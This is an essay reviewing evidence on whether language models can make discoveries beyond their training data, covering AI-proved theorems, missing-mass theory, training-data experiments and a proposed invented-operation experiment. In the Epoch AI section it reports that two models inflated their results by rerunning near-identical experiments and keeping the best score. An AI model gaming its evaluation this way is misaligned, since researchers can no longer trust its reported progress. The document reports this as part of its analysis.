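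Whether reinforcement learning elicits a capability or creates one also depends on how many attempts the developer can make. An answer with a probability of one in a million is very unlikely to appear in 256 attempts, but it would appear at least once in three million attempts 95 percent of the time. A developer with more computing power can therefore elicit what a smaller laboratory would have to create by other means, as long as a checker can recognize the rare success. For an open problem in mathematics, a computer can recognize a correct proof written in a form it can check, even though no training text contains the answer.

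## New mathematical proofs and scientific discoveries

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved several theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. No training text contained these proofs, so they are the hardest cases to reconcile with the claim that a model cannot go beyond its data. The claim might still be nearly right if each proof only combined published steps in a new order. Public accounts of three of the results describe which ideas came from earlier work.

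### An operator with no invariant subspace

The linear operator that turns (x, y) into (2x, 3y) maps each axis into itself, so each axis is an *invariant subspace*. In a complex vector space of finite dimension two or more, every linear operator has an invariant subspace other than the zero vector and the whole space. The invariant subspace problem is whether the same holds in ℓ², the space of infinite sequences of complex numbers whose squared absolute values have a finite sum. There, the operator must be bounded, meaning it stretches vectors by at most a fixed factor, and the subspace must be closed, meaning it contains the limits of its convergent sequences.

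On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, which proves that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no by constructing a bounded operator on ℓ² that has no closed invariant subspace apart from the two trivial ones. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on the Spanish blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, traces where the ideas came from. Per Enflo and Charles Read had built such operators in the 1980s, but only on Banach spaces that are not Hilbert spaces, whereas ℓ² is a Hilbert space. In October 2026, OpenAI published a result on *hyperinvariant* subspaces. A subspace is hyperinvariant for an operator T if every operator that commutes with T maps the subspace into itself. Fewer subspaces meet this condition, so it is easier to build an operator that has no nontrivial ones.

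Claude read a construction taken from OpenAI's result on 5 November, while working on the problem, and had a proof on 14 November. OpenAI had separated the blocks of its operator with projections that commute with T. If P is such a projection, then

T(Px) = P(Tx)

so T maps everything in the block back into the block. The block is itself an invariant subspace, which means that this method could not settle the full problem. Claude instead coupled copies of the same block through small perturbations. This was a real mathematical step, but it started from a construction only weeks old.

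Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and worked with Claude on the wording. The proof also passed Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. Lean does not check whether the formal statement is the one people meant to prove. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), by the website Go Check Yourself, compared the formal statement with the intended one and confirmed that the theorem is about Hilbert spaces. The audit also ran the proof through three separate checkers. The theorem contradicts two 2023 preprints, one by Enflo, so the literature contained wrong conclusions as well as useful methods.

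### Older ideas in two other proofs

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009, concerns polynomials whose inputs are bits and whose values stay between 0 and 1. The *influence* of a bit is the change in the polynomial's value when someone flips that bit, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example

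f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of x₃ is 0.01, and that of x₁ is 0.02, because flipping x₁ changes f only when x₂ is 1. The conjecture states that a polynomial of degree d and variance v has a bit whose influence is at least a fixed power of v/d, however many bits there are. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer readings of the input than an ordinary computer needs.

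The startup PSI (Physical Superintelligence) ran its own research system on a non-public Anthropic model. On the third day, the system had a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The proof passed checking in Lean, and the system later improved the result twice. The proof builds on ideas from several mathematicians, including Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer. Guy Blanc and three colleagues, who in August had proved a special case of what the conjecture predicts, told PSI that the proof "draws on and extends several lines of work". Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, thinks people would very likely have found a proof given some more years. He does not know how much PSI's system added to the model.

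The third result concerns the discrete Fourier transform, which converts n samples of a signal into n frequencies. The fast Fourier transform, published in 1965, does this in about n log n operations. On 24 November, OpenAI proved that about n√(log n) operations are enough and that no method can use substantially fewer. The proof applies to a model of computation in which each operation forms a weighted sum of two earlier values. When n is one million, n log n is about 20 million and n√(log n) is about 4.5 million, so the saving is at most four- or fivefold, even before counting the constant factors these estimates omit. In *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, Maier (2026) expects very little practical change because the model of computation ignores memory access and numerical precision.

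Earlier work had fallen much further short. In 2023, Josh Alman and Kevin Rao reduced the constant in front of n log n for a related transform, and in autumn 2026, OpenAI preprints and online contributors saved a tiny power of the logarithm. The proof that no method can do much better uses a theory from a companion paper, which also underlies OpenAI's work on matrix multiplication. Some of the ideas therefore came from a literature that AI systems were extending, so a count of the ideas in the original training text would not include them.

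How much these results rely on earlier work varies a great deal. OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and later corrected the announcement to credit Spanish researchers. The researchers told RTVE that the method was theirs (*El "juego de ecuaciones" que acercó a matemáticos españoles*, 2026). *El problema de Navier-Stokes, resuelto* (2026), on Matemáticas y sus fronteras, names Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez Zoroa as the two central figures.

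OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems, seems to owe much less to earlier work. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years. Moshkovitz wrote that OpenAI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike the encodings that specialists had used. This is direct testimony from a specialist that one of the central ideas was new, although it was a first impression of a badly written paper, and Moshkovitz suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist.

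### Answers that experts did not expect

OpenAI's October release included an algorithm that multiplies two n-digit numbers in slightly fewer than n log n steps. Harvey (2026) writes in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* that specialists widely believed n log n to be optimal. A model that could only give the answer its training text made most likely should therefore have failed to find the algorithm. Yet the algorithm builds directly on one that David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven published in 2021, so published methods led to a result that contradicted published opinion.

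A similar example is the exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, which is the smallest power for which computers can multiply two n × n matrices in about n^ω steps. OpenAI proved that ω is exactly 9/4, although Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues saying they were extremely confident that it was 2.

Training text still strongly influences what a model states as fact. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when polynomial maps have inverses. A couple of days later, Cook, in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before the discovery. Claude replied that no counterexample existed. Reporting recent news and searching for a counterexample are different capabilities, and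 only the first requires text written after the event.

The training text may also affect which problems a model pursues. In August, Anthropic (2026) described an attempt by an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function linked to the prime numbers. The attempt failed, but the model raised the share of zeros proved to satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. Its early responses were sceptical, and it reached this result only after encouraging prompts. Anthropic suggests that it may have learned from its training how hard open problems are. By late November, Alpöge and Anthropic had a proof of the full hypothesis, so the August failure was a poor guide to what such models could do.

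### Sutton's argument against imitation

In June 2026, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued that supervised generative training cannot yield discoveries. Such training teaches a model to produce outputs like the examples it receives. This might be a limitation because if a model gives high probability to a better next step than the one in the training text, the next-token loss penalizes it just as it would penalize a mistake. Distinguishing a better step from a mistake requires testing the step itself.

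One reply is that the people who wrote the training data were often inventive, so a model trained only to imitate them can learn ways of finding new things. Learning how mathematicians work out the next step helps a model predict the next line of an unfamiliar proof, much as learning to carry helps it predict the answers to unfamiliar sums. A model that has learned this can also continue a proof that nobody has finished.

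A second reply is that a search can supply the missing test. If a model writes a correct proof once in a million attempts, a checker that accepts it provides log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20, bits of information about which attempt to keep. The training text did not supply that information in any usable form. The axioms in the text imply the theorem, but they also imply theorems that no system has proved.

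Sutton could accept the second reply, because reinforcement learning involves learning from tests. The proofs come from systems that combine pretraining with reward training or long searches, so they don't show what supervised training could achieve alone. They refute the broader claim that systems built on language models cannot discover anything, but Sutton's claim about the training method needs a separate test.

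### Estimating what a sample lacks

A model that makes discoveries has to give some probability to statements it has never seen. How much it should give is an old statistical problem. Suppose someone sees ten birds in a garden: four sparrows, three robins, a wren, a heron and a kingfisher. Three species appeared once, so the *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is 3/10. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) calls this chance the *missing mass*, the total probability of everything the sample lacks.

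The estimate works because of a simple identity. If a species has probability p, the chance of seeing it exactly once in n + 1 draws is (n + 1) p(1 − p)ⁿ. Dividing by n + 1 leaves p(1 − p)ⁿ, which is the chance that the species is absent from the first n draws and appears in the next. Adding up all species gives

expected number seen once in n + 1 draws / (n + 1) = expected missing mass after n draws

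*Forking* (2026) tested a version of the estimate on real text by predicting how often a familiar context would have a new continuation. For bigram contexts that had occurred once in training, the estimate was 69.9 percent and the measured share was 79.0 percent. Across contexts that had occurred up to 1,000 times, the estimates were 86 to 94 percent of the measured values.

In 2023, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala applied this idea to hallucination, the production of false statements. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, state the result as follows. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of false statements that a model generates is at least

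μ − c − 3e^(−m)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/N)

N is the number of training documents, each stating one fact, and μ is the number of facts seen exactly once, divided by N. The calibration error c measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies, averaged over statements to which it gives similar probabilities. A larger m means there are more false statements for each true one. With a million documents, μ = 0.2, perfect calibration, m = 20 and δ = 0.05, at least 19.5 percent of the statements would be false.

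A calibrated model sets aside about the right amount of probability for unseen facts but can't tell which unseen statements are true. The theory assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. That assumption is reasonable for arbitrary facts, such as the year a novel came out, but not for sums or theorems, which follow from rules. It also rules out discovery almost entirely, because nearly all of the probability set aside for unseen facts would go to false statements.

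### Facts seen once and the rate of discovery

Uzunoglu and colleagues relax this assumption by adding a *frontier* of unseen statements that the data makes plausible without settling them. Each has a probability of being true between α and β. If ρ is the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier, and if calibration and sampling errors are small, then roughly

α(1 − ρ)μ ≤ expected probability of a discovery ≤ βμ

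With α = 0.1, β = 0.3, ρ = 0.5 and μ = 0.2, between 1 and 6 percent of the model's outputs would be discoveries. Doubling the share of facts seen once would double both limits. Within the frontier, the model would produce between 2.3 and 9 false statements for each discovery. That ratio is acceptable when outputs can be checked reliably and with little effort, which may help explain why models have done so well in mathematics.

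The researchers tested the prediction by fine-tuning two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B. In one task, a model received a set of chemical elements, target properties and a description of a crystal structure without its composition, and had to give the exact formula. The training examples came from the November 2024 version of a database, and the test formulas first appeared in the September 2025 version. In the other task, the model had to find the single change to a DNA sequence that would produce a given pattern of activity in three cell types.

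The researchers built training sets of equal size in which the share of examples seen once ranged from 0 to 100 percent. For materials, "seen once" meant that no other training example used the same set of elements. The models made more discoveries as this share rose, in both tasks and with either one attempt or 16. When the researchers repeated the same materials data three or five times in the second stage of training, calibration worsened and this relationship disappeared, as the theory predicts. Varied DNA data helped with materials only when the training also included materials data.

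A simpler explanation is that the models benefited from seeing more combinations of elements. To rule this out, Uzunoglu and colleagues fixed the number of combinations at 5,000 and the number of examples at 10,000, and discoveries still rose. But this control also changes how the examples are spread across combinations. When no combination is seen only once, each has two examples. When 40 percent of the examples are of combinations seen only once, 4,000 combinations have one example each and the other 1,000 have six each. The gain could come from having more examples of some combinations, or from the uneven mixture.

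The experiments also fit the theory only loosely. The Good–Turing estimate assumes a random sample from the source, but the researchers chose their training sets to have particular shares of facts seen once, so those shares no longer estimate how much of the source is missing. The experiments are good evidence that the make-up of the training data affects what a model can find, but they don't establish that facts seen once are the cause.

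These results bear on Sutton's claim. In the first stage, the models received only supervised fine-tuning on formulas, yet they produced correct formulas that were not in the training examples. The discoveries are small, since the prompt already named the elements. Both models had also received other kinds of training before this stage.

### A training method that models did not find

Machine learning research has no equivalent of Lean, because new methods can be judged only by expensive, noisy experiments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether models could invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong existing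 method to improve on, and no internet access.

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. But its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15 percent after adjustments for the slowdown and for improvements outside the rules. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical runs and keeping the best. If a useless method is run 20 times and the scores vary randomly along a bell curve, the best score will on average be almost 1.9 standard deviations above the true value. A search needs a test that rewards only real progress, but these models exploited random variation in their test scores. Lean can't be exploited this way, because rechecking a wrong proof never makes it pass.

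Newer models that had probably trained on the paper also fell short, so its absence from the training data is probably not the full explanation. GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest score with a partial version of the human method. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several failed experiments. Claude Fable 5 failed to match the original even when it received the paper's full text. The models therefore had difficulty carrying out the idea as well as having it, which a theory based only on which ideas occur in the text would not predict. The test covers a single invention, and the Riemann hypothesis is a reason not to treat such a failure as a permanent limit.

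### Restricting what a model has read

The most direct way to test what a model can discover from a given body of text is to train it only on text from before a set date and ask for something that people discovered later. Uzunoglu and colleagues' materials task and Epoch AI's test both approximate this. Neither is conclusive, because a formula may appear in a paper years before it enters a database, and a single invention is weak evidence about inventions in general. Training a model on much older text would leave a wider gap between the data and the discovery, but there is far less old text, so the model might fail only because it had too little to learn from. Introductions and footnotes added later to old books could also reveal the answers.

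Researchers could use the autumn proofs for a more precise experiment. They could run the same model many times on the invariant subspace problem, with and without OpenAI's October construction, using the same amount of computation in each case. They could do the same for the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with the papers by Lovett and Zhang and by Reimer, but they would have to remove those papers from the training text as well as from what the model is given to read.

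The proofs show that a model can produce results that its training text does not contain, and that it need not follow the majority opinion in that text. They do not rule out a weaker claim, that published ideas determine which discoveries a model can reach with a given amount of search. Researchers could test this by withholding a key construction from the training data and counting how many more attempts a proof takes. An increase of a hundred times, for example, would measure how much the model relied on that construction. If the number of attempts did not change, the resemblance between the proofs and the earlier literature would be much weaker evidence of how the models found them.

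## What a theory of functional learning would have to specify

A theory of functional learning would predict, from new training data, what a model will be able to do on inputs unlike that data. Researchers could test one such prediction, for a single theorem, by withholding a key construction from the training data and counting how many more attempts the model needs to prove the theorem. A general theory would also have to cover invented facts, planetary orbits and ciphers, and no existing theory does. Experiments on those cases show which details a prediction needs, because the results often changed when researchers changed something the theories had not specified.

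### What to state before the test

A complete forecast has seven parts:

- The unit learned, such as a word pair, a fact, a method or a skill. Razeghi and colleagues linked a model's arithmetic errors to how rare the numbers were, but Ruis and colleagues found that documents demonstrating a method mattered more than documents containing the answers.
- The distribution. "The data" can mean the text itself, the mix of tasks in it or the process that produced it. Vafa and colleagues' transformer predicted orbits almost perfectly but could not apply the law of gravity that had produced them.
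- A measure of how new an input is, fixed before the test.
- The exposure needed, including the wording as well as the number of examples. Thirty wordings of a fact did not help Berglund and colleagues' models answer the reversed question.
- The learner, meaning the network's design, optimizer, starting weights and seed. Zhao and colleagues produced both successful and failed models from the same data by changing only the seed.
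- The behaviour predicted on held-out inputs, including the form of the question and the number of attempts. In *Connecting the Dots*, models predicted examples like those in training more reliably than they stated the fact behind them.
- The result that would refute the theory.

Cagnetta and colleagues' theory of fading correlations supplies most of these parts, but it predicts only the average loss. The quantization model predicts when skills appear, but nobody can list the units it assumes for ordinary text. Both describe training from scratch, so neither covers further training of a pretrained model, whose starting weights carry what it has already learned. A theory must also include some description of the learner, because Reizinger and colleagues showed that models with equal test losses can behave differently.

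### How much exposure is enough

How much exposure a model needs depends on its size and the spacing of the examples, as well as their number. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) inserted invented tasks into ordinary pretraining text and trained models with 4 million to 4 billion weights from scratch. In each task, 100 random tokens stood for secret numbers. One task was to compare two of the numbers, and the other was modular addition, which keeps only the remainder of a sum after division by a fixed number. The models trained on half of the 10,000 possible pairs and were tested on the other half to see whether they had learned the rule.

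The researchers varied how often examples of a task appeared, from about a thousand in every training batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned rarer tasks. Even with the same total number of examples, models that received 100 every 100 batches had a higher loss on the task than models that received one in every batch.

Huang and colleagues explain the effect of size with a simplified theory, in which each task consists of features and a network has room for a fixed number of them. It keeps the features with the highest

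utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature

Suppose task A makes up 95 percent of the data and task B 5 percent, and the features of each have strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The first five features of A have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, and the first feature of B has a utility of 0.05. A network with room for four features learns only the first four features of A, however long it trains, while one with room for five also learns the first feature of B.

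In a small network, updates from common text can also erase what a rare example taught before the next such example arrives. The researchers compared updates from ordinary text with the direction of change that the comparison task required. The two were almost unrelated in a model with a billion weights, where their average cosine was near zero, but overlapped erratically in a model with 20 million weights, where the average was 0.10 with a spread of 0.09.

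A claim such as "a model needs 100 examples" is therefore incomplete without the model's size and the spacing of the examples. The evidence from language models covers only two invented tasks, and Huang and colleagues did not test larger models or unusually long training.

### When "similar" means "successful"

In *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, a model's success at a task depends on "sufficiently similar tasks" in the training data. Without a measure of similarity, the theory can be criticized as circular. If people call two tasks similar because a model can do both, the theory amounts to the claim that the model succeeds when it succeeds, and no result could count against it.

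For example, a defender of the theory could explain o1-preview's success at joining the second letters of words by saying that its reinforcement learning must have included similar tasks. That may be true, but the defender could explain any success the same way.

The theory could also explain why models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. AI companies train on much the same material, so a task close to one model's data is probably close to another's. But if the scores had been unrelated, a defender could have blamed differences in the data. The theory can fit even more results because it allows for rare tasks that divide into common ones, and people can find common steps in almost any task after a model has succeeded at it.

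Opponents of the theory can make the same mistake if they count every failure as a slip or the result of a bad prompt, because then their claim that a model has learned a general procedure is impossible to refute. Both sides need a measure of novelty that doesn't depend on the model's answers.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, provide such a measure for a restricted class of tasks. In the main one, a random table f₁ turns two symbols into a hidden symbol, and a second random table f₂ combines that with a third symbol:

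answer = f₂(f₁(a, b), c)

Two pairs of symbols count as interchangeable if, in the training data, they give the same answer with at least k different third symbols and never give different answers with the same third symbol. An unseen input is *covered* if swapping interchangeable parts can turn it into a training example. Suppose k is 1 and the data shows that "red, cup, tree" and "blue, hat, tree" have the same answer. If the data also gives the answer for "red, cup, moon", then "blue, hat, moon" is covered. A program can work out which inputs are covered before anyone trains a model.

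The researchers trained small transformers on 10,000 examples with 50 symbols. On inputs outside coverage, accuracy stayed at about 2 percent, the level of guessing, however long training lasted. The models learned covered inputs sooner when more shared contexts supported the swap. One shared context was rarely enough in practice. With 5,000 examples, every test input made of familiar parts was covered if only one shared context was required (k = 1), but the models needed about 20,000 examples to get nearly all of these inputs right.

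Chang and colleagues also proved that, for n symbols, a learner that relies only on such swaps needs a number of examples that grows roughly as

n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)

For k = 2, the exponent is 2.25. The measured exponent ranged from 2.13 to 2.28 in transformers with 68 million to 1.5 billion weights, and was 2.00 in Mamba, a different network design. At an exponent of 2.26, doubling the number of symbols requires about 4.8 times as many examples.

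This theory avoids circularity because its measure of novelty comes from the data alone. But random tables leave a model little to learn except which parts are interchangeable. Real arithmetic has other regularities, such as a + b = b + a, that could help a model succeed on inputs outside the coverage. Chang and colleagues treat these as mechanisms separate from swapping parts, so a success outside the coverage would show that a model had done more than swap parts. The method also requires fixed-length inputs made from a known set of symbols, so it can't yet measure novelty in web text.

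### Experiments that exclude a rival

In January 2026, Michaud acknowledged that no clean experiment could yet falsify the quanta hypothesis, the basis of Michaud and colleagues' quantization model. The hypothesis fits both sudden and gradual improvements, so neither counts against it. It could still be true, but its successes are weaker evidence than they would be if other results could have contradicted it.

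In *Strong Inference*, the biophysicist Platt (1964) quotes the biologist W. A. H. Rushton: "A theory which cannot be mortally endangered cannot be alive." Platt argued that fields such as molecular biology advanced quickly because their researchers routinely listed several explanations, designed experiments to exclude at least one, then refined those that remained and repeated the process.

Platt takes one of his examples from Francis Bacon, who asked whether a body's weight comes from its own nature or from the Earth's attraction. Bacon proposed comparing a pendulum clock with a spring clock, then taking both up a tall steeple. If the pendulum clock ran slower there, the Earth's attraction caused weight.

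By this standard, a loss that falls as a power law is weak evidence for any one theory of scaling, because the quanta hypothesis, the theory of fading correlations and the softmax theory all predict it. To help distinguish between theories, an experiment needs a possible outcome that at least one rival theory rules out.

Ruling out a theory of machine learning is also harder than Bacon's example suggests. If a model fails a test, the theory may be wrong, but the learning rate may also have been too low or the question badly worded. Researchers have to check the last two possibilities separately, or a defender of the theory can use them to explain away any failure.

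Qu proposes measuring a model's separate skills and its complete solutions before reward training, then classifying the model by thresholds set in advance. Qu has no principled way to choose these thresholds. Qu also explained Gemma's unexpected improvement only after finding a few early successes in its training logs. The explanation is plausible, but it needs a new test in which someone counts such successes first.

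### Teaching a model an invented operation

Documents that define an invented arithmetic operation would make a good test because researchers can control everything the model reads about it. For *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) wrote 75 hypothetical news items. One defined the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) × y, and a multiple-choice question asked for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Models with at least 3 billion weights usually answered such questions well when the news was in the prompt but poorly after plain fine-tuning on it.

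Fine-tuning on paraphrases helped little. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that the model had written with the news in its context nearly closed the gap in mathematics and coding for larger models. But those answers could include worked examples, so the result doesn't show that a model can learn an operation from its definition alone. When Park and colleagues put the news before the same questions in each training conversation, the benefit almost vanished. They suggest that the model could already answer using the news in its context, so it had little left to learn.

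In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) trained models on some functions with both Python code and worked examples, and on others with the code alone. Qwen3-14B learned a function from its code about as well as from 100 worked examples. Training on code worked better than training on prose descriptions, but both were less reliable than putting the definition in the prompt. The worked examples for other functions were important because training a model to predict a definition does not by itself reward it for applying that definition.

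A further experiment could test three explanations of what such documents teach. It would use an operation with a made-up name:

x tav y = (x + 2y) × y

For example, 3 tav 4 is 11 × 4, or 44. Researchers would fine-tune models on documents that define tav and vary three things:

- the number of worked examples (0, 10, 100 or 1,000), all with numbers from 1 to 50
- the wording of the definition (prose or code)
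- prior skill, by first giving half of the models extra practice at multiplication and the other half the same amount of unrelated text

Definitions and worked examples would appear in separate documents, to avoid the problem that Park and colleagues found.

According to the lookup account, a model stores the worked examples and answers a new question by copying the answer from the nearest one, meaning the example whose two numbers differ least in total from those in the question. These answers would almost always be wrong, because even nearby pairs usually have different results. For example, 3 tav 4 is 44 but 3 tav 5 is 65.

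On the composition account, the model learns to combine operations it can already perform, in the stated order, so its accuracy should depend on how well it does each step. Suppose that before training on tav, it doubles correctly 99 percent of the time, adds correctly 98 percent of the time and multiplies correctly 80 percent of the time. If errors are independent, it should get 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.80, or about 78 percent, of new pairs right. If the figures for three-digit numbers are 98, 95 and 40 percent, it should get about 37 percent of those pairs right.

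On the functional account, a model trained on the definition can use it as well as if it were in the prompt. The trained model's accuracy on each test should therefore equal the *prompt score*, which is the accuracy of the same model before training on tav, with the definition in its prompt.

| Test | Lookup account | Composition account | Functional account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs seen in worked examples | Near 100% | At least 78% | At least the prompt score |
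| New pairs from 1 to 50 | Near 0% | 78% | Prompt score |
| Three-digit numbers | Near 0% | 37% | Prompt score |
| Inverse on new pairs (which number tav 4 is 44?) | Near 0% | Near 0% | Prompt score |
| New pairs inside a word problem | Near 0% | 78% × accuracy on the other steps | Prompt score |

Testing on new pairs would distinguish the lookup account from the other two. If each number counts as one symbol, every unseen pair is outside the coverage by Chang and colleagues' measure, because no two numbers are interchangeable. Replacing either number in a pair with a different one always changes the answer. Extra practice offers another check. If it raises accuracy at multiplication from 80 to 95 percent, the composition account predicts 92 percent on new pairs, while the lookup account predicts no change.

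The composition and functional accounts might predict similar scores on long numbers, because poor multiplication would limit the score under either account. Their predictions should differ on the inverse, where a model has to find x from y and the answer r by calculating r/y − 2y. For r = 44 and y = 4, this gives 11 − 8, or 3. The documents never state this formula, but a model with the definition in its prompt may be able to derive it. If the prompt score for the inverse is also low, the test can't distinguish the accounts and the researchers need a simpler operation.

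The researchers would set the refuting results before training. For example:

- The lookup account fails if models score above 10 percent on new pairs without any worked examples.
- The composition account fails if the score on the inverse is at least half the prompt score in most runs.
- The functional account fails if the score on the inverse is below half the prompt score in most runs, even with 1,000 worked examples.

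The first result would not refute a version of the lookup theory in which doubling, adding and multiplying count as similar tasks. But that version makes the same predictions as the composition account.

To control for leakage, the researchers would choose the name and formula after the developers had released the base models, and check that these models score near zero before training on the documents. In half of the runs, the documents would define tav with 3y instead of 2y, which makes 3 tav 4 equal to 60. If models trained on that version still answered 44, they must have got the answer from somewhere other than the definition. The comparison would also rule out a general improvement in arithmetic as the cause of success. If the researchers use another model to paraphrase the documents, they should filter out any worked examples or inverse formulas it adds.

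Each condition needs many seeds. If only one run in five learns the inverse, ten runs would all miss it 11 percent of the time, but twenty would all miss it only 1 percent of the time. With two base models from different families and twenty seeds per condition, the full design has 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 conditions and 640 runs, which is practical for small models. If an account held for one base model and failed for the other, it would need to include the starting weights. The researchers would choose the learning rate using a different invented operation, so that they could not tune the rate to favour one account of tav.

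### What each kind of evidence can support

The tav experiment varies the training data and random seeds, and tests models outside their training distribution. Researchers can also trace the influence of training data or examine a network's internal activity. Each method has a typical confound, a second factor that could produce the same result.

| Kind of evidence | What it can support | What it can undermine | Usual confound |
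|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the data | A property of the text causes a capability | The claim that the property makes no difference | The change also alters difficulty, length or variety |
| Tracing influence | Certain documents affect an answer | The claim that only documents containing the answer matter | The method approximates the effect and covers only a sample of documents |
| Changing seeds | Chance affects which capability appears | The claim that data and model size fix the outcome | Too few runs, or runs that vary only part of the network |
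| Probing internals | The network's activity contains certain information | The claim that the information is absent | The probe may do the calculation itself, or the network may not use the information |
| Testing outside the distribution | The model can apply a rule to new inputs | The claim that it only retrieves stored answers | New inputs may be equivalent to old ones, or harder for other reasons |

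Changing the training data gives the most direct evidence about a distributional theory, but only if the change is narrow. When Chen and colleagues damaged text to remove parallel phrases, for example, the damage may also have affected the models in another way. The swapped definitions of tav mostly avoid this problem because they differ in only one number.

Probing can overstate or understate what a network has learned. In the orbit experiments, a readout recovered much of the force from a network that predicted forces badly after fine-tuning. Chang and colleagues found the opposite problem when they changed their task so that the second symbol affected both the hidden symbol and the final step. After 36,000 passes through nearly all possible combinations, a transformer reached 96 percent accuracy, but its activity did not group inputs by the hidden symbol alone. It formed separate groups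 for each value of the second symbol, so a search for a single representation of each hidden symbol would have missed what the network was using.

Changing a network's activity, as Baherwani and colleagues did with attention patterns, gives stronger evidence than reading it, because it shows whether the activity affects the output. Researchers could test tav in a similar way. For 3 tav 4, models trained on the two definitions should represent different intermediate values, 11 for x + 2y and 15 for x + 3y. If a probe finds 11 equally well in both groups, the probe is probably doing the addition itself. If it finds the right value in each group, replacing the activity for 11 with the activity for 15 should change the answer from 44 to 60.
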